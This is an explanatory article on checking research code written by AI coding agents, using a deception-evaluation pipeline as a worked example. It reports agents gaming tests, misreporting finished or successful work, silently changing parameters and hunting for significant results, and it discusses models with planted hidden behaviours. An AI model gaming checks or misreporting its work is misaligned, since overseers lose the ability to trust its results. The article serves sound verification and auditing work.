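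Even a formal proof can miss defects if the agent chose what to prove. For example, an agent could prove that a loop adds numbers correctly when the input is zero, and prove nothing about other inputs. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 12 defective packages of code, specification and proof, and all 12 passed the proof checker. Separate AI audits checked whether each proof covered the requested behaviour. They found all 12 defects and accepted the 12 sound packages that were paired with the defective ones.

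### Degrees of independence

Tests are least independent when the agent writes them in the same session as the code. Such tests still catch crashes, typing mistakes and later changes that alter the code's behaviour, but they provide little evidence that the agent understood the task.

A fresh session that receives only the team's instructions can't copy the behaviour of code it hasn't seen. It may still misread the instructions in the same way as the first session, especially if it runs the same model. On Mehta's repair tasks, GPT-5 often failed all five attempts with similar patches, which suggests that this risk is real. If the instructions don't mention missing verdicts, the new session also has to guess how to handle them, as the first one did.

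Researchers can also write the tests themselves before the agent writes any code. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with concrete test cases, because this makes researchers spell out the expected outputs, unusual cases and ways the code might fail. It warns about "paper tests", which pass because the agent has filled in made-up data or dummy functions, and advises researchers to watch for changes to the tests. In The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist and co-author of the rules, gives an example of why a researcher's own checks matter. Poldrack had Claude Code rewrite a brain-imaging tool to run on a Mac's graphics chip. The agent reported that it had worked, but quick testing showed that the program wasn't using the chip at all and ran much more slowly than the original.

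Bridgeford and colleagues also think models are very good at suggesting unusual cases that a researcher might miss. Together with the results from Hamidi and colleagues, this suggests having the model propose inputs and the researcher decide what the output should be. For example, a model asked what could go wrong when reading a judge's comment would quite likely list a comment with no verdict. The researcher would then have to decide how to grade that comment, and would probably not choose "not deceptive".

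The strongest protection comes from tests that the agent can neither see nor edit. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) told agents to follow written instructions that a test contradicted, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of tasks from real software projects. Hiding the tests reduced such passes to nearly zero, but it also made agents worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks because they could no longer check their work against the tests. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their ordinary performance and prevented edits, though not every other violation. Giving agents a way to stop and ask for a person cut GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% on a related set of tasks, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

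Those models are more than a year old, and Zhong and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke the behaviour. In everyday work, agents don't seem to tamper with tests more than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved an agent with 95,759 that showed no sign of one, across 391 Java projects. Within the same project and for changes of similar size, the odds of adding tests were about 1.5 times higher with an agent. The odds of modifying existing tests were 24 to 30% lower, and of deleting them 23 to 49% lower.

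This is reassuring, but the study covers only changes that the projects accepted, not those that reviewers rejected for weakening a test. Fewer modifications can also leave old tests out of date. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on those that still passed without checking the updated behaviour. If a safety team changes its definition of deception halfway through a project, the old grader tests may keep passing, with no failure to prompt the agent to update them.

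A small team can let the agent read and run one set of tests that it can't edit, and keep a second set outside the project folder. The researcher runs the second set before trusting a result. If the agent sees that set's failures and fixes them one by one, the second set stops being independent too, and the researcher needs some new cases.

### Visible and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much visible tests can flatter an agent's work. They set 30 programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers then ran held-out tests that combined the same features and added no new requirements. They define the gap as

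Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed).

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and held-out scores varied widely. On one database task, a program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. It could join two tables and group rows separately, but it couldn't group rows by a column from a joined table.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, though size predicted the gap only loosely. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. For programs under 10,000 lines, which would include most research pipelines, the worst gap was 21 points. Most failures were features that didn't work together or unusual cases that the program handled wrongly. Deliberate exploits were rare, although *SpecBench* calls the gap "reward hacking".

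The bug in the deception experiment also comes from how two parts interact. The length limit works as intended and the grading function reads complete comments correctly, so separate tests of each would pass. The error appears only when a long answer uses up the judge's limit and the function receives a truncated comment. A test that sends a few real, long answers through the whole pipeline is much more likely to expose the problem.

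Giving agents harder visible tests isn't a reliable fix. When *SpecBench* added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, rose by 25 points on a C compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. Researchers therefore can't assume that passing more tests means better code unless some of the tests were kept from the agent.

### Invariants

An experiment's main result has no known right answer to test against. A team can create one by planting an effect in the data, or recompute the result with a slower program it trusts. It can also check invariants, which are conditions that any correct result must meet. Luu recently saw an agent's analysis in which one task was using 514% of the available resources. A one-line check that shares never exceed 100% would have caught this error, even if nobody knew the right figure.

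Useful invariants for a safety experiment include:

- Each arm has as many rows after a merge as before it.
- No question appears in both the fine-tuning data and the test data.
- The probabilities a model assigns to a full set of alternative answers sum to one, within rounding.
- Both arms received the same questions, and no answer appears twice.
- Every sampled answer has exactly one grade.

The last of these looks as though it should catch the deception bug, but the buggy pipeline satisfies it. The function supplies "not deceptive" for every missing verdict, so the grades file contains 500 grades for 500 answers. To find the fault, the check has to look at the judge's comments before the agent's function processes them:

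```python
planned = 500
endings = ("VERDICT: deceptive", "VERDICT: not deceptive")

for arm, comments in judge_comments.items():
    found = sum(c.strip().endswith(endings) for c in comments)
    if found != planned:
        raise ValueError(f"{arm}: {planned} answers sampled, {found} verdicts found")
```

The code counts the comments that end in one of the two permitted verdicts and compares that count with the number of answers in the experiment's plan. For the baseline, it finds 300 verdicts for 500 answers and stops the run before anyone has seen a plot. It doesn't call the agent's function, so a mistake in that function can't affect the count. A researcher can write the check in a few minutes without opening the rest of the project. In The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs*, a neuroscience lab describes the same approach. It writes scripts to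 check a model's output instead of asking the model to check itself.

Real judges sometimes fail to return a verdict, and a check that stops the run whenever one is missing will soon frustrate the team. The team can calculate how many missing verdicts to tolerate. Because the pipeline counts every missing verdict as honest, the true rate in an arm can exceed the reported rate by at most the share of verdicts that are missing. If 1% of the baseline's verdicts were missing, its true rate could be at most 13% instead of the reported 12%, and an eight-point gap would shrink to seven points at worst. If 40% were missing, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 52%, so the gap would not be evidence of an effect.

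The agent shouldn't be able to change this threshold. The agent introduced the bug while fixing a crash, and if the new check stops a run, it may treat that as another crash to fix.

### Metamorphic and random tests

A metamorphic test changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, shuffling the answers shouldn't change the deception rate, and researchers can check this without knowing the correct rate. The table lists four such changes to the saved answers and judge comments from the deception experiment.

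| Change | Expected effect | What the buggy pipeline does |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the answers within each arm | Both rates stay the same | Passes |
| Include every answer twice | Both rates stay the same | Passes |
| Swap the names of the two arms | The difference changes sign | Passes |
| Swap "deceptive" and "not deceptive" in every verdict | A rate of *p* becomes 1 − *p* | Fails: the baseline goes from 12% to 48% instead of 88% |

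The last change exposes the bug. Of the baseline's 500 comments, 60 were judged "deceptive", 240 were judged "not deceptive", and 200 had no readable verdict. The code counts those 200 as "not deceptive" both before and after the swap, so the deceptive rate goes from 60/500 (12%) to 240/500 (48%). The two rates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 60%, and the missing 40% is the share of comments without a verdict. The fine-tuned arm passes because its rate goes from 20% to 80%.

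The duplication test is worth running even though the rates pass. If the code treats the copies as new answers, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.3 points to about 1.6, although there is no new data. A team that sees this knows that accidental duplicates would make its results look more certain than they are, and can add a check for them.

Some metamorphic tests require new model calls. One such test raises the judge's length limit, which shouldn't change the deception rate much. In this experiment, a high enough limit would increase the baseline from 12% to 20%, and the effect would disappear.

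In property-based testing, the researcher states a property that the code should have, and a tool generates hundreds of random inputs to look for one that violates it. For the grading function, the tool could take complete judge comments and cut each one off at a random point. The function should then return either the original verdict or "unreadable". When the tool cuts off a final verdict of "deceptive", the agent's version returns "not deceptive" and fails the test.

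Centaur relied on tests of this sort and wrote almost none by hand. Luu argues that a thousand different tests are more likely to find a bug than the same test run a thousand times. He reports that asking a model to write a fuzzer, a program that feeds random inputs to other code, turns up real and often serious bugs in most projects within minutes. But these fuzzers still miss basic cases, and he finds they work well only if a person explains how the inputs should vary.

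### Testing the tests

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of executable lines that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they exercise, such as the true and false outcomes of an "if". Researchers can use low coverage to find untested code, but high coverage is weaker evidence that the code is well tested, because a suite can run every line without meaningfully checking the results, as *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) points out.

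Mutation testing checks whether the tests would notice a mistake. A tool makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is

killed mutants / (killed mutants + surviving mutants),

leaving out any mutants that behave exactly like the original.

Suppose the agent's grading function has three tests. One gives it a complete comment that ends in "deceptive", and another a complete comment that ends in "not deceptive", and both check the returned label. The third gives it a comment with no verdict and checks only that the function doesn't crash. Together they run every line and both outcomes of the "if", so statement and branch coverage are both 100%. A tool then creates five mutants:

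| Mutant | Result |
|---|---|
| Search for "RESULT" instead of "VERDICT" | Killed |
| Reverse the test for a missing verdict | Killed |
| Return the whole matched text instead of the label | Killed |
| Return "deceptive" when there is no verdict | Survives |
| Return "unreadable" when there is no verdict | Survives |

The score is 3/5, or 60%. Both surviving mutants change the line that contains the bug, so the result shows the researcher where to look even though coverage was 100%. Somebody still has to decide what should happen when there is no verdict, because the tests don't establish it.

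If the researcher only tells the agent to raise the score, the agent can make the third test expect "not deceptive". That kills both survivors and brings the score to 100%, but the tests now pass only if the bug is present. A mutation score measures whether tests fail when the code changes, not whether their expected answers are right. It may also be a poor guide to the harder faults in model-written code. When Hamidi and colleagues selected tests to maximise the mutation score, the tests triggered 32.2% of the difficult faults, compared with 32.9% for tests selected for statement coverage and 38.9% for branch coverage. Mutation testing is probably most useful on a short, important function, where a person can look at each survivor.

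### Faults nobody thought of

The main objection to these checks is that people only test for problems they have thought of. After Bau published the fractal page, a reader reported that it showed only a black screen on a PC. Bau had been testing on a Mac and replied that "the tests must be good". *SpecBench* describes a much larger example, a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision. It passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs and 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests, but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The suite that guided development contained only valid programs, so nobody had noticed that the compiler accepted invalid ones.

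Supporters of testing reply that a broad check can catch faults nobody foresaw. The team in the deception experiment didn't expect a length limit to cut off the judge's comments, but a rule that 500 answers must produce 500 verdicts catches that fault. It would also catch requests that time out, comments in which the judge refuses to give a grade, and a loader that skips lines it can't read. Random inputs can also test cases that nobody listed. When a bug does get through, Bridgeford and colleagues advise having the model write a test that would have caught it, so the same bug can't return unnoticed. Centaur generally kept every test that had found a bug, and the full collection took three months to run.

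That process depends on somebody discovering the bug. Luu hasn't managed to get agents to keep improving the tests without outside feedback, such as occasional human input or user reports. Users report problems when a product breaks, but few people are in a position to report a wrong deception rate.

Some faults pass every check described here. A judge that finishes all its comments but grades long answers more leniently would still return 500 verdicts for 500 answers. The baseline would pass all four tests in the metamorphic table, but the baseline's deception rate would be too low. To find this fault, the team has to test the judge on answers whose correct grades they already know.

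## Known-answer and planted-effect checks

Testing a judge on answers whose grades the team already knows is part of a wider approach, in which some researchers run the whole pipeline on inputs with known results before they trust its results for a new model. They treat the pipeline as a measuring instrument, much as thermometer makers check a new design in melting ice before anyone uses it on a patient.

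A known-answer check gives researchers a correct result to compare against, which experiments usually lack. For example, a researcher can assemble a file in which exactly 100 of 500 answers are deceptive and see whether the pipeline reports a 20% deception rate. This tests the judge and the settings along with the code, and it takes about as much work for 30,000 lines of code as for 300. However, researchers only learn how the pipeline treats inputs like the known ones. In the deception experiment, several standard checks pass despite the bug because their inputs lack the feature that triggers it.

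### Tiny inputs and deliberate nonsense

The quickest check takes a few minutes: the researcher makes up an input small enough to work through by hand, writes down the expected result, and then runs the code. For the deception pipeline, the input could be five judge comments, two ending in "deceptive" and three in "not deceptive", so the deception rate should be 40%. If the code returns 60%, it has probably swapped the labels. If it returns 0.4%, it is dividing by a fixed 500 instead of the number of comments.

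A test on five made-up judge comments would probably miss the agent's bug, because whoever writes them will tend to include a verdict in each one. Real comments are better because only 60% of those in the baseline arm contain a verdict, so five picked at random would all contain one only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

In the bioinformatics newsletter *4 tests before you trust vibe-coded results*, Tang (2026) also recommends giving code invalid input, such as an empty file or text where numbers belong. Good code should stop with a clear error. This test exposes the deception bug, because the agent's function returns "not deceptive" when it receives an empty comment.

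Tang also borrows two kinds of controls from the laboratory: positive controls, which are inputs that should produce a result, and negative controls, which should not. In gene-activity data from female donors, for example, activity should be close to zero for certain genes on the Y chromosome and high for the gene XIST. If the pattern is reversed, somebody has probably mixed up the samples. A safety team could use as controls a model instructed to lie on every question and another instructed to copy out the right answer.

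### Reproducing a known number

Before measuring something new, a team can run its pipeline on something already measured. Suppose an earlier paper asked the baseline model the same questions, collected 500 answers and found a deception rate of 20%, but the team's pipeline returns 12%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the team might still attribute the gap to a newer version of the model or a different judge rather than a bug. And if the only published figure came from a model that writes short answers, a pipeline with a bug that affects only long answers would still reproduce it.

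In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) gave Claude Code eleven published algorithms from fields including image segmentation and molecular simulation. As a known-answer check, the agent had to reproduce a result from each paper before improving on it. It reported an improvement in all eleven cases. Suwannik accepted the results without auditing the code line by line or running it outside the agent's session, and calls them preliminary.

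Some of the agent's first reimplementations didn't match the values in the papers' tables, and the comparison helped find mistakes in formulas. But this check covers only the old algorithm, because no table contains the right value for the improved one. The agent also misidentified dataset files and used a synthetic dataset without flagging a problem. The results looked plausible, so it was up to the human researcher to question them.

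Published numbers can't always serve as known answers either. One paper's public code gave different counts from the article, possibly because the code was a different version. Another paper relied on a proprietary simulator, so the comparison used a substitute calibrated to approximate the original setup. If a team adjusts a program until it matches a published number, the match is no longer independent evidence that the program is correct.

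A team can also use its own earlier measurements as the known answer. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, studied why a small game-playing model loses skill when the game doesn't wait for its decisions. AI agents wrote the experiment and analysis scripts. The team wanted to save time by running three evaluations at once on one computer. They first tested this setup on a scripted player whose accuracy they knew from five solo runs, and decided in advance to accept only a result between 86.2% and 89.2%. All three copies of the player scored between 53% and 58%, which the team could have mistaken for real results if they hadn't known the correct score. They went back to running these evaluations one at a time.

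### Examples with known grades

To test the grading step, the team can label some answers by hand, run them through the judge and the agent's code, and compare the grades. Suppose the team picks 50 short, clear-cut answers, the judge finishes every comment, the code reads every verdict, and all 50 grades match. By the sampling formula, no errors in 50 cases suggests an error rate below about 6%, but only for short, clear-cut answers like these.

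If the team instead draws 50 real answers at random from the baseline arm, about 10 will be deceptive, and about 4 of those will be mislabeled as honest. The chance of seeing no mismatch is about 1.5% (0.92⁵⁰). Choosing 25 deceptive and 25 honest baseline answers works even better, because about 10 of the deceptive ones should be mislabeled. But somebody has to read long answers and decide which ones are deceptive.

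Labelled answers also reveal the judge's own mistakes. Suppose the judge and the code together catch a share *s* of deceptive answers and wrongly flag a share *f* of honest ones. If a model deceives at rate *p*, the pipeline will on average report

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

In the deception experiment, *f* is zero in both arms, but *s* is 0.6 in the baseline arm and 1 in the fine-tuned arm. A difference in *s* alone can create an apparent effect, so the labelled set has to include answers from both arms. Leniency towards long answers would also lower *s* in the baseline arm. A team that knows *s* and *f* can calculate the true rate as (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), though it should still find out why *s* is low.

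Before they trained anything, Shin and colleagues similarly tested their metric on scripted players that they knew differed in skill. A careful player hit 99.7% of its shots, while one that fired whenever an enemy was within 15 degrees hit 31.9%. The careful player hit only 43.1% when the team delayed its decisions by a tenth of a second. If these players had scored about the same, the team would have known that the metric or the code was wrong.

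They also ran every analysis script on positive and negative controls before running it on the real results. They registered their plans in advance, had a program check every reported number against the log files, and reviewed the work themselves. They credit these checks as a group with catching two errors, so it isn't clear what the controls would have caught alone.

One of the errors was in a statistic on how often the trained model agreed with its scripted teacher. The statistic included decisions made after the player had run out of ammunition, when the teacher's choice no longer affected accuracy. Agreement was 69.7% in a small pilot, and 88.8% in a much larger set of games with those decisions left out. The other error was in the manuscript. An agent asked to typeset it cut the text from 7,545 words to about 1,100 and reported that it had finished. The team noticed because it was counting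 words, pages and citations.

### Null runs

In a null run, the same model goes into both arms, so any difference must come from chance or an error. A test at the 5% level will report a significant difference in about 5% of null runs even if the pipeline is correct. In 200 correct null runs, the expected number of false alarms is 200 × 0.05 = 10, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. A count of 14 is unremarkable, but a count of 30 means something is wrong. A single null run provides little evidence, because even a pipeline that raises false alarms 30% of the time will usually pass it.

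To keep the cost of two hundred runs down, the team can collect one large set of answers from one model and repeatedly split it at random into two arms. This tests only the statistics, though. Collecting new answers for each arm also tests whether the pipeline treats both arms the same way, for example by giving them the same system prompt.

The deception pipeline passes either way, because two copies of the same model lose the same share of verdicts. Both arms show about 12% with the baseline model and about 20% with the fine-tuned one.

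Null runs are better at exposing statistics that make results look too certain. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) studied Agent Security Bench, a benchmark that measures how often attacks on AI agents succeed. They ran the same undefended agents several times and changed only Python's hash seed, a setting that happened to affect the order in which the agents saw their tools. The variance of the attack success rate was 1.7 times what independent test cases would produce. A test that understated the variance by that factor would raise a false alarm in about 13% of null runs. When Bounite and Iklassov drew a separate random tool order for each case, the ratio fell to 0.9.

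Running an agent's finished script on data with no true effect does not test the choices the agent made while writing it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. An analyst who ran 15 independent tests on such data and reported only the best one would also find something significant about 54% of the time.

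The request invited the agents to search. A team can avoid this problem by fully specifying its analysis in advance, but many researchers leave some choices to the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent on random subsets of the data to see whether it picks the same analysis more often when the result looks favourable. In a replication exercise, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. In simulations, the correction that Gunsilius and colleagues based on these reruns brought the false-alarm rate close to 5%.

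*Phantom Evidence* (2026), which examines how generative AI produces false positives in science, likewise recommends putting negative controls through the whole analysis, including the rules for selecting results. Suppose the agent in the deception experiment tried three definitions of deception and kept the one with the largest gap. Each null run should do the same. If the three tests were independent, about 14% of null runs would show a significant difference at the 5% level.

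### Shuffled labels

Shuffling creates a null from existing data, without new model calls. For the deception experiment, the researcher pools the 1,000 recorded grades, randomly splits them into two arms of 500 and recalculates the difference, then repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The pool contains 160 grades of "deceptive", so each shuffled arm has a rate of about 16%. As expected, the differences centre on zero, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points.

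The pipeline passes. Hardly any of the shuffles will match the reported gap of eight points, and a researcher could mistake this for confirmation that fine-tuning increased deception. Shuffling only tests whether chance assignment of grades to the two arms could have produced the gap. It can't separate an effect of fine-tuning from the systematic difference in missing verdicts between the arms.

Shuffling is more useful for code that learns from labels. Interpretability researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict something, such as whether the model is lying. If they shuffle the "lie" and "truth" labels before training, the probe's accuracy on a balanced set of new examples should fall to about 50%. If it stays at 90%, the code may be testing the probe on the examples it was trained on.

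*Phantom Evidence* uses the score on such a control to judge how strong the original result is. If a method picks the right one of 100 options 90% of the time, it succeeds 90 times as often as guessing would. That factor holds only if the method scores 1% on the control. If clues in the options let the method score 10% on scrambled inputs, the factor would be 9.

### Planted effects

To plant an effect of known size, the team could copy the baseline arm, replace 100 of its honest answers with deceptive ones, and compare the copy with a fresh baseline run. The true deception rates are 40% for the copy and 20% for the baseline, so the pipeline should report a difference of about 20 points.

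A correct pipeline's estimate should fall within two standard errors of the planted effect size about 95% of the time. The standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60/500 + 0.20 × 0.80/500), about 2.8 points, so the team should accept any estimate from about 14 to 26 points. If the planted answers are as long as the baseline's own, the buggy pipeline reports about 24% and 12%. That 12-point difference is outside the range, so the check correctly fails.

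A smaller effect might not expose the bug. With 50 planted answers, the expected difference is 10 points and the acceptable range is about 5 to 15. The buggy pipeline reports about 6 and passes. The team can get a clearer result by keeping a list of the planted answers and counting how many the pipeline labels "deceptive". A correct pipeline labels all of them "deceptive", apart from any that the judge misgrades. The buggy one labels 60 of 100 that way, give or take 5.

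This works only if the planted answers go through the step that fails and have the feature that makes it fail:

| Where the team plants 100 deceptive cases in the baseline arm | Number that come back | Check |
|---|---|---|
| In the finished table of grades | 100 | Passes |
| As complete judge comments | 100 | Passes |
| As short answers that the judge grades | 100 | Passes |
| As long answers in the baseline's own style that the judge grades | About 60 | Fails |

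The team should plant the effect as early in the pipeline as it can, in the same form as the real data. For example, it could ask the baseline model to write misleading answers in its usual style and length, then have a person confirm that each answer is deceptive. Planting the effect in the table of grades is easier, and an agent asked to "add a planted-effect test" might well do that, but this tests only the arithmetic after grading.

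Bounite and Iklassov found a very similar bug in Agent Security Bench, which counts a request that fails for technical reasons as a failed attack. When they tested one defence on Mistral-Nemo-12B, the model's chat template rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 requests, compared with 4 without the defence. The reported attack success rate fell only from 30.5% to 30.0%. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%. In four other runs, the templates rejected all 400 requests, and the benchmark reported that no attack had succeeded. A few planted attacks that were known to work would have exposed the problem.

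Researchers can also plant effects to find the smallest difference a pipeline can detect. Bounite and Iklassov took saved runs of Llama-3.1-8B and changed a random set of successful attacks in one arm to failures, lowering its success rate by a known amount. A standard test that compared one run per arm detected a 3-point effect only 29.5% of the time. A test that averaged six runs per arm detected it in all 2,000 trials, and a 2-point effect in 74.5% of them. Because they planted these effects in saved verdicts, they tested only the statistics and could not have found the rejected requests.

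### Blind injections in physics

Physicists have planted effects for much longer, often without telling the people who analyse the data. In the LIGO and Virgo projects, which look for gravitational waves, a small team could add a fake signal to the detectors and reveal it only when the analysis was complete. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports finding one such signal, dated 16 September 2010, and estimates that noise alone would produce an event that strong about once in 7,000 years.

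That estimate came from a kind of null run. The physicists shifted the detectors' recordings relative to one another by more time than a gravitational wave takes to travel between sites, so any remaining match had to be accidental. The planted signal exposed a problem with this method. Five accidental matches were at least as strong as the signal, and all five paired the signal in one detector with noise in the other. When the physicists left out the seconds around the signal, they found no accidental match that strong. They had to consider whether to include a real signal in the data used to estimate its background noise.

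*Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, recounts that scientists wrote a full article about a signal and voted to submit it if the signal proved to be real. The signal turned out to be planted, and slightly out-of-date injection software partly explained some details that had puzzled them. When a planted-effect check fails, the fault may therefore be in the code that planted the effect. This matters even more if an agent wrote that code too. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), a coding assistant wrote the code that planted hazards in an evaluation of AI agents. The researchers specified the hazards themselves, tested the code with validity checks and used 21 control runs to test the detectors.

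An earlier LIGO injection shows why it helps to plant a fake signal before the filtering step. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), the signal arrived while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking one detector, and a data-quality rule rejected it. The team investigated and concluded that the shaking did little to weaken the case for the signal. If someone had added the signal after filtering, the team would not have learned that the rule could discard a good candidate.

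Dark-matter physicists call a similar practice salting. *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) describes replacing an undisclosed number of events with artificial ones. Each artificial event had a different recorded waveform but kept the timestamp and other details of the event it replaced. Because the analysts didn't know which events were fake, they were less able to tune their selection rules to the particular events in the data.

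*Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) points out that the main difficulty is making believable fakes. Safety researchers have the same problem, since a model instructed to lie may do so more blatantly than one that deceives on its own.

Like held-out tests, planted cases are worth hiding from a coding agent. One person can plant them and keep the list private. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), two coding agents ran a simple search on simulated data with 100 planted signals, and one changed the minimum signal strength without reporting it. The researchers could identify the change because they had defined the correct procedure in advance. They note that this check isn't possible when agents choose the method themselves.

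### Models with planted behaviours

Safety researchers can also plant a known flaw in a model through training, and they call the result a model organism. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a collection of models with hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on cases where they know the right answer.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used some of these models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* to test a method that looks for hidden behaviours by briefly training a small share of a model's parameters. They first checked which models clearly showed their intended behaviour, and kept seven. Without this step, they might have blamed their method for missing a behaviour that wasn't there. They also trained five pairs of models, with a hidden behaviour in only one model of each pair. Ten existing attacks produced the behaviour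 about equally often in both models of a pair, while the new method distinguished the two models in all five pairs.

Planting a behaviour in a model can have side effects that distort the test. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that 80 models from one public collection had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's chat quality, and that their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. In a second collection, of 19 models, the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool may therefore fail on a model with a planted behaviour because training damaged the model. Some training methods also leave obvious traces in a model's internal activity, which can make the behaviour unrealistically easy to find.

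Interpretability researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty with compiled transformers. They write a short program and translate it into a network's weights, so they know what each part computes. But these networks are much smaller and tidier than trained models, so a tool that works on them may still fail on a trained one. A network with random weights can serve as a negative control. If a tool finds equally convincing "concepts" in the random network, the team can't assume that a trained model learned the concepts the tool finds in it.

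Planted cases also depend on the team's own idea of what it is measuring. If all 100 planted answers contain outright lies, a judge that detects lies but misses misleading omissions will still flag all 100. The pipeline would pass the check, but the deception rate it reports could be too low for any model that misleads people mainly by leaving things out.

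## Rewriting the critical parts by hand

Some researchers write a second version, by hand, of the few lines of code that a claim depends on. They run both versions on the same data and investigate any difference. Unlike a known-answer check, this works on the team's real data, where nobody knows the right answer. The handwritten version is the trusted one, which programmers call a reference implementation. It can be slow and simple because the team uses it only for checking.

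The usual candidates are short pieces of code that define what the experiment measures, such as the metric, the grading rule, the split between training and test data, and the loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce). Code that intervenes on the model is another candidate, for example code that adds a vector to the model's internal activity at a particular layer. If it adds the vector at the wrong layer, the model may still write fluent answers, so the team may miss the mistake and conclude that the vector has no effect.

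To choose which code to rewrite, a researcher can ask of each piece whether the main claim would still hold if only that piece were wrong. In the deception experiment, the claim might not hold if there were a mistake in reading the verdicts or calculating the two rates. These steps take perhaps 30 lines of a 3,000-line pipeline.

### Comparing two versions

The handwritten version and the agent's version need the same inputs. In an experiment on language models, this usually means running both on saved answers, because a model asked the same question again may answer differently. Comparing results case by case is also better than comparing totals. If a grader misses 20 of 100 deceptive answers and wrongly flags 20 honest ones, it flags the same number of answers as a perfect grader but disagrees with it on 40 answers.

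The handwritten code should produce exactly the same grades and counts as the agent's code. Decimal results often differ slightly because computers round as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Researchers therefore decide in advance how large a difference to accept. Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution*, a guide to adding models to a widely used software library, sets a tolerance of 0.001 for comparing the output of a model's new code with that of the original. That tolerance would be too loose for a study measuring an effect of about 0.001.

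When the final outputs differ, the researcher next looks for the first step at which the two versions produce different results. The Hugging Face guide tells contributors to compare intermediate values in order, starting with the numbers that represent the input text and continuing through each layer of the network. Modular's *Layer comparison* describes a similar procedure for that company's software. If each comparison takes a lot of work, the researcher can use bisection, which means checking the middle layer, then the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a model with 32 layers, this takes five comparisons. The researcher also has to switch off anything random. Dropout, for example, disables random parts of a network during training, and two correct versions will differ if it is still on.

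In *Writing scientific code using agents*, Erick Matsen, who runs a computational biology lab at the Fred Hutch cancer center, describes two ways to write the second version. One is to write part of a model in a "horribly slow but obviously correct way", with nested loops that handle one item at a time, and then use that code to test the fast version, which processes whole tables of numbers at once. The other is to write a very readable program for a small subset of the data, check it carefully, and confirm that the full pipeline gives the same results on that subset.

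Nested loops are good at exposing a common mistake in language-model code. Suppose a program calculates the average loss per token (a short piece of text) for one answer of 10 tokens and another of 100, and the true average is 2 for both. To fit both answers into one table, the fast version of the program fills out the short one with 90 zeros. If it then averages over the whole row, it reports 0.2 for the short answer instead of 2. A loop that goes through only the real tokens reports 2, so comparing the two results reveals the mistake.

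### Checking against a trusted program

Sometimes a trusted version of the program already exists to test the agent's code against. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Siddharth Mishra-Sharma (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, describes having Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The agent worked for a few days with little supervision and continually tested its code against CLASS, an established program for the same calculation. The target was agreement within 0.1%, because CLASS agrees with the field's other standard program about that closely. When results differed, the agent could use CLASS to narrow down where the error began. This matters because a small early mistake in the calculation shifts everything after it.

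The new program came within 1% of CLASS across its outputs, but it isn't accurate enough in every regime for production use. For a while, the agent compared the two programs at only one set of cosmological parameters, so it could have missed errors that appeared only at other values. It also spent hours on bugs that, in Mishra-Sharma's view, a cosmologist would have spotted instantly.

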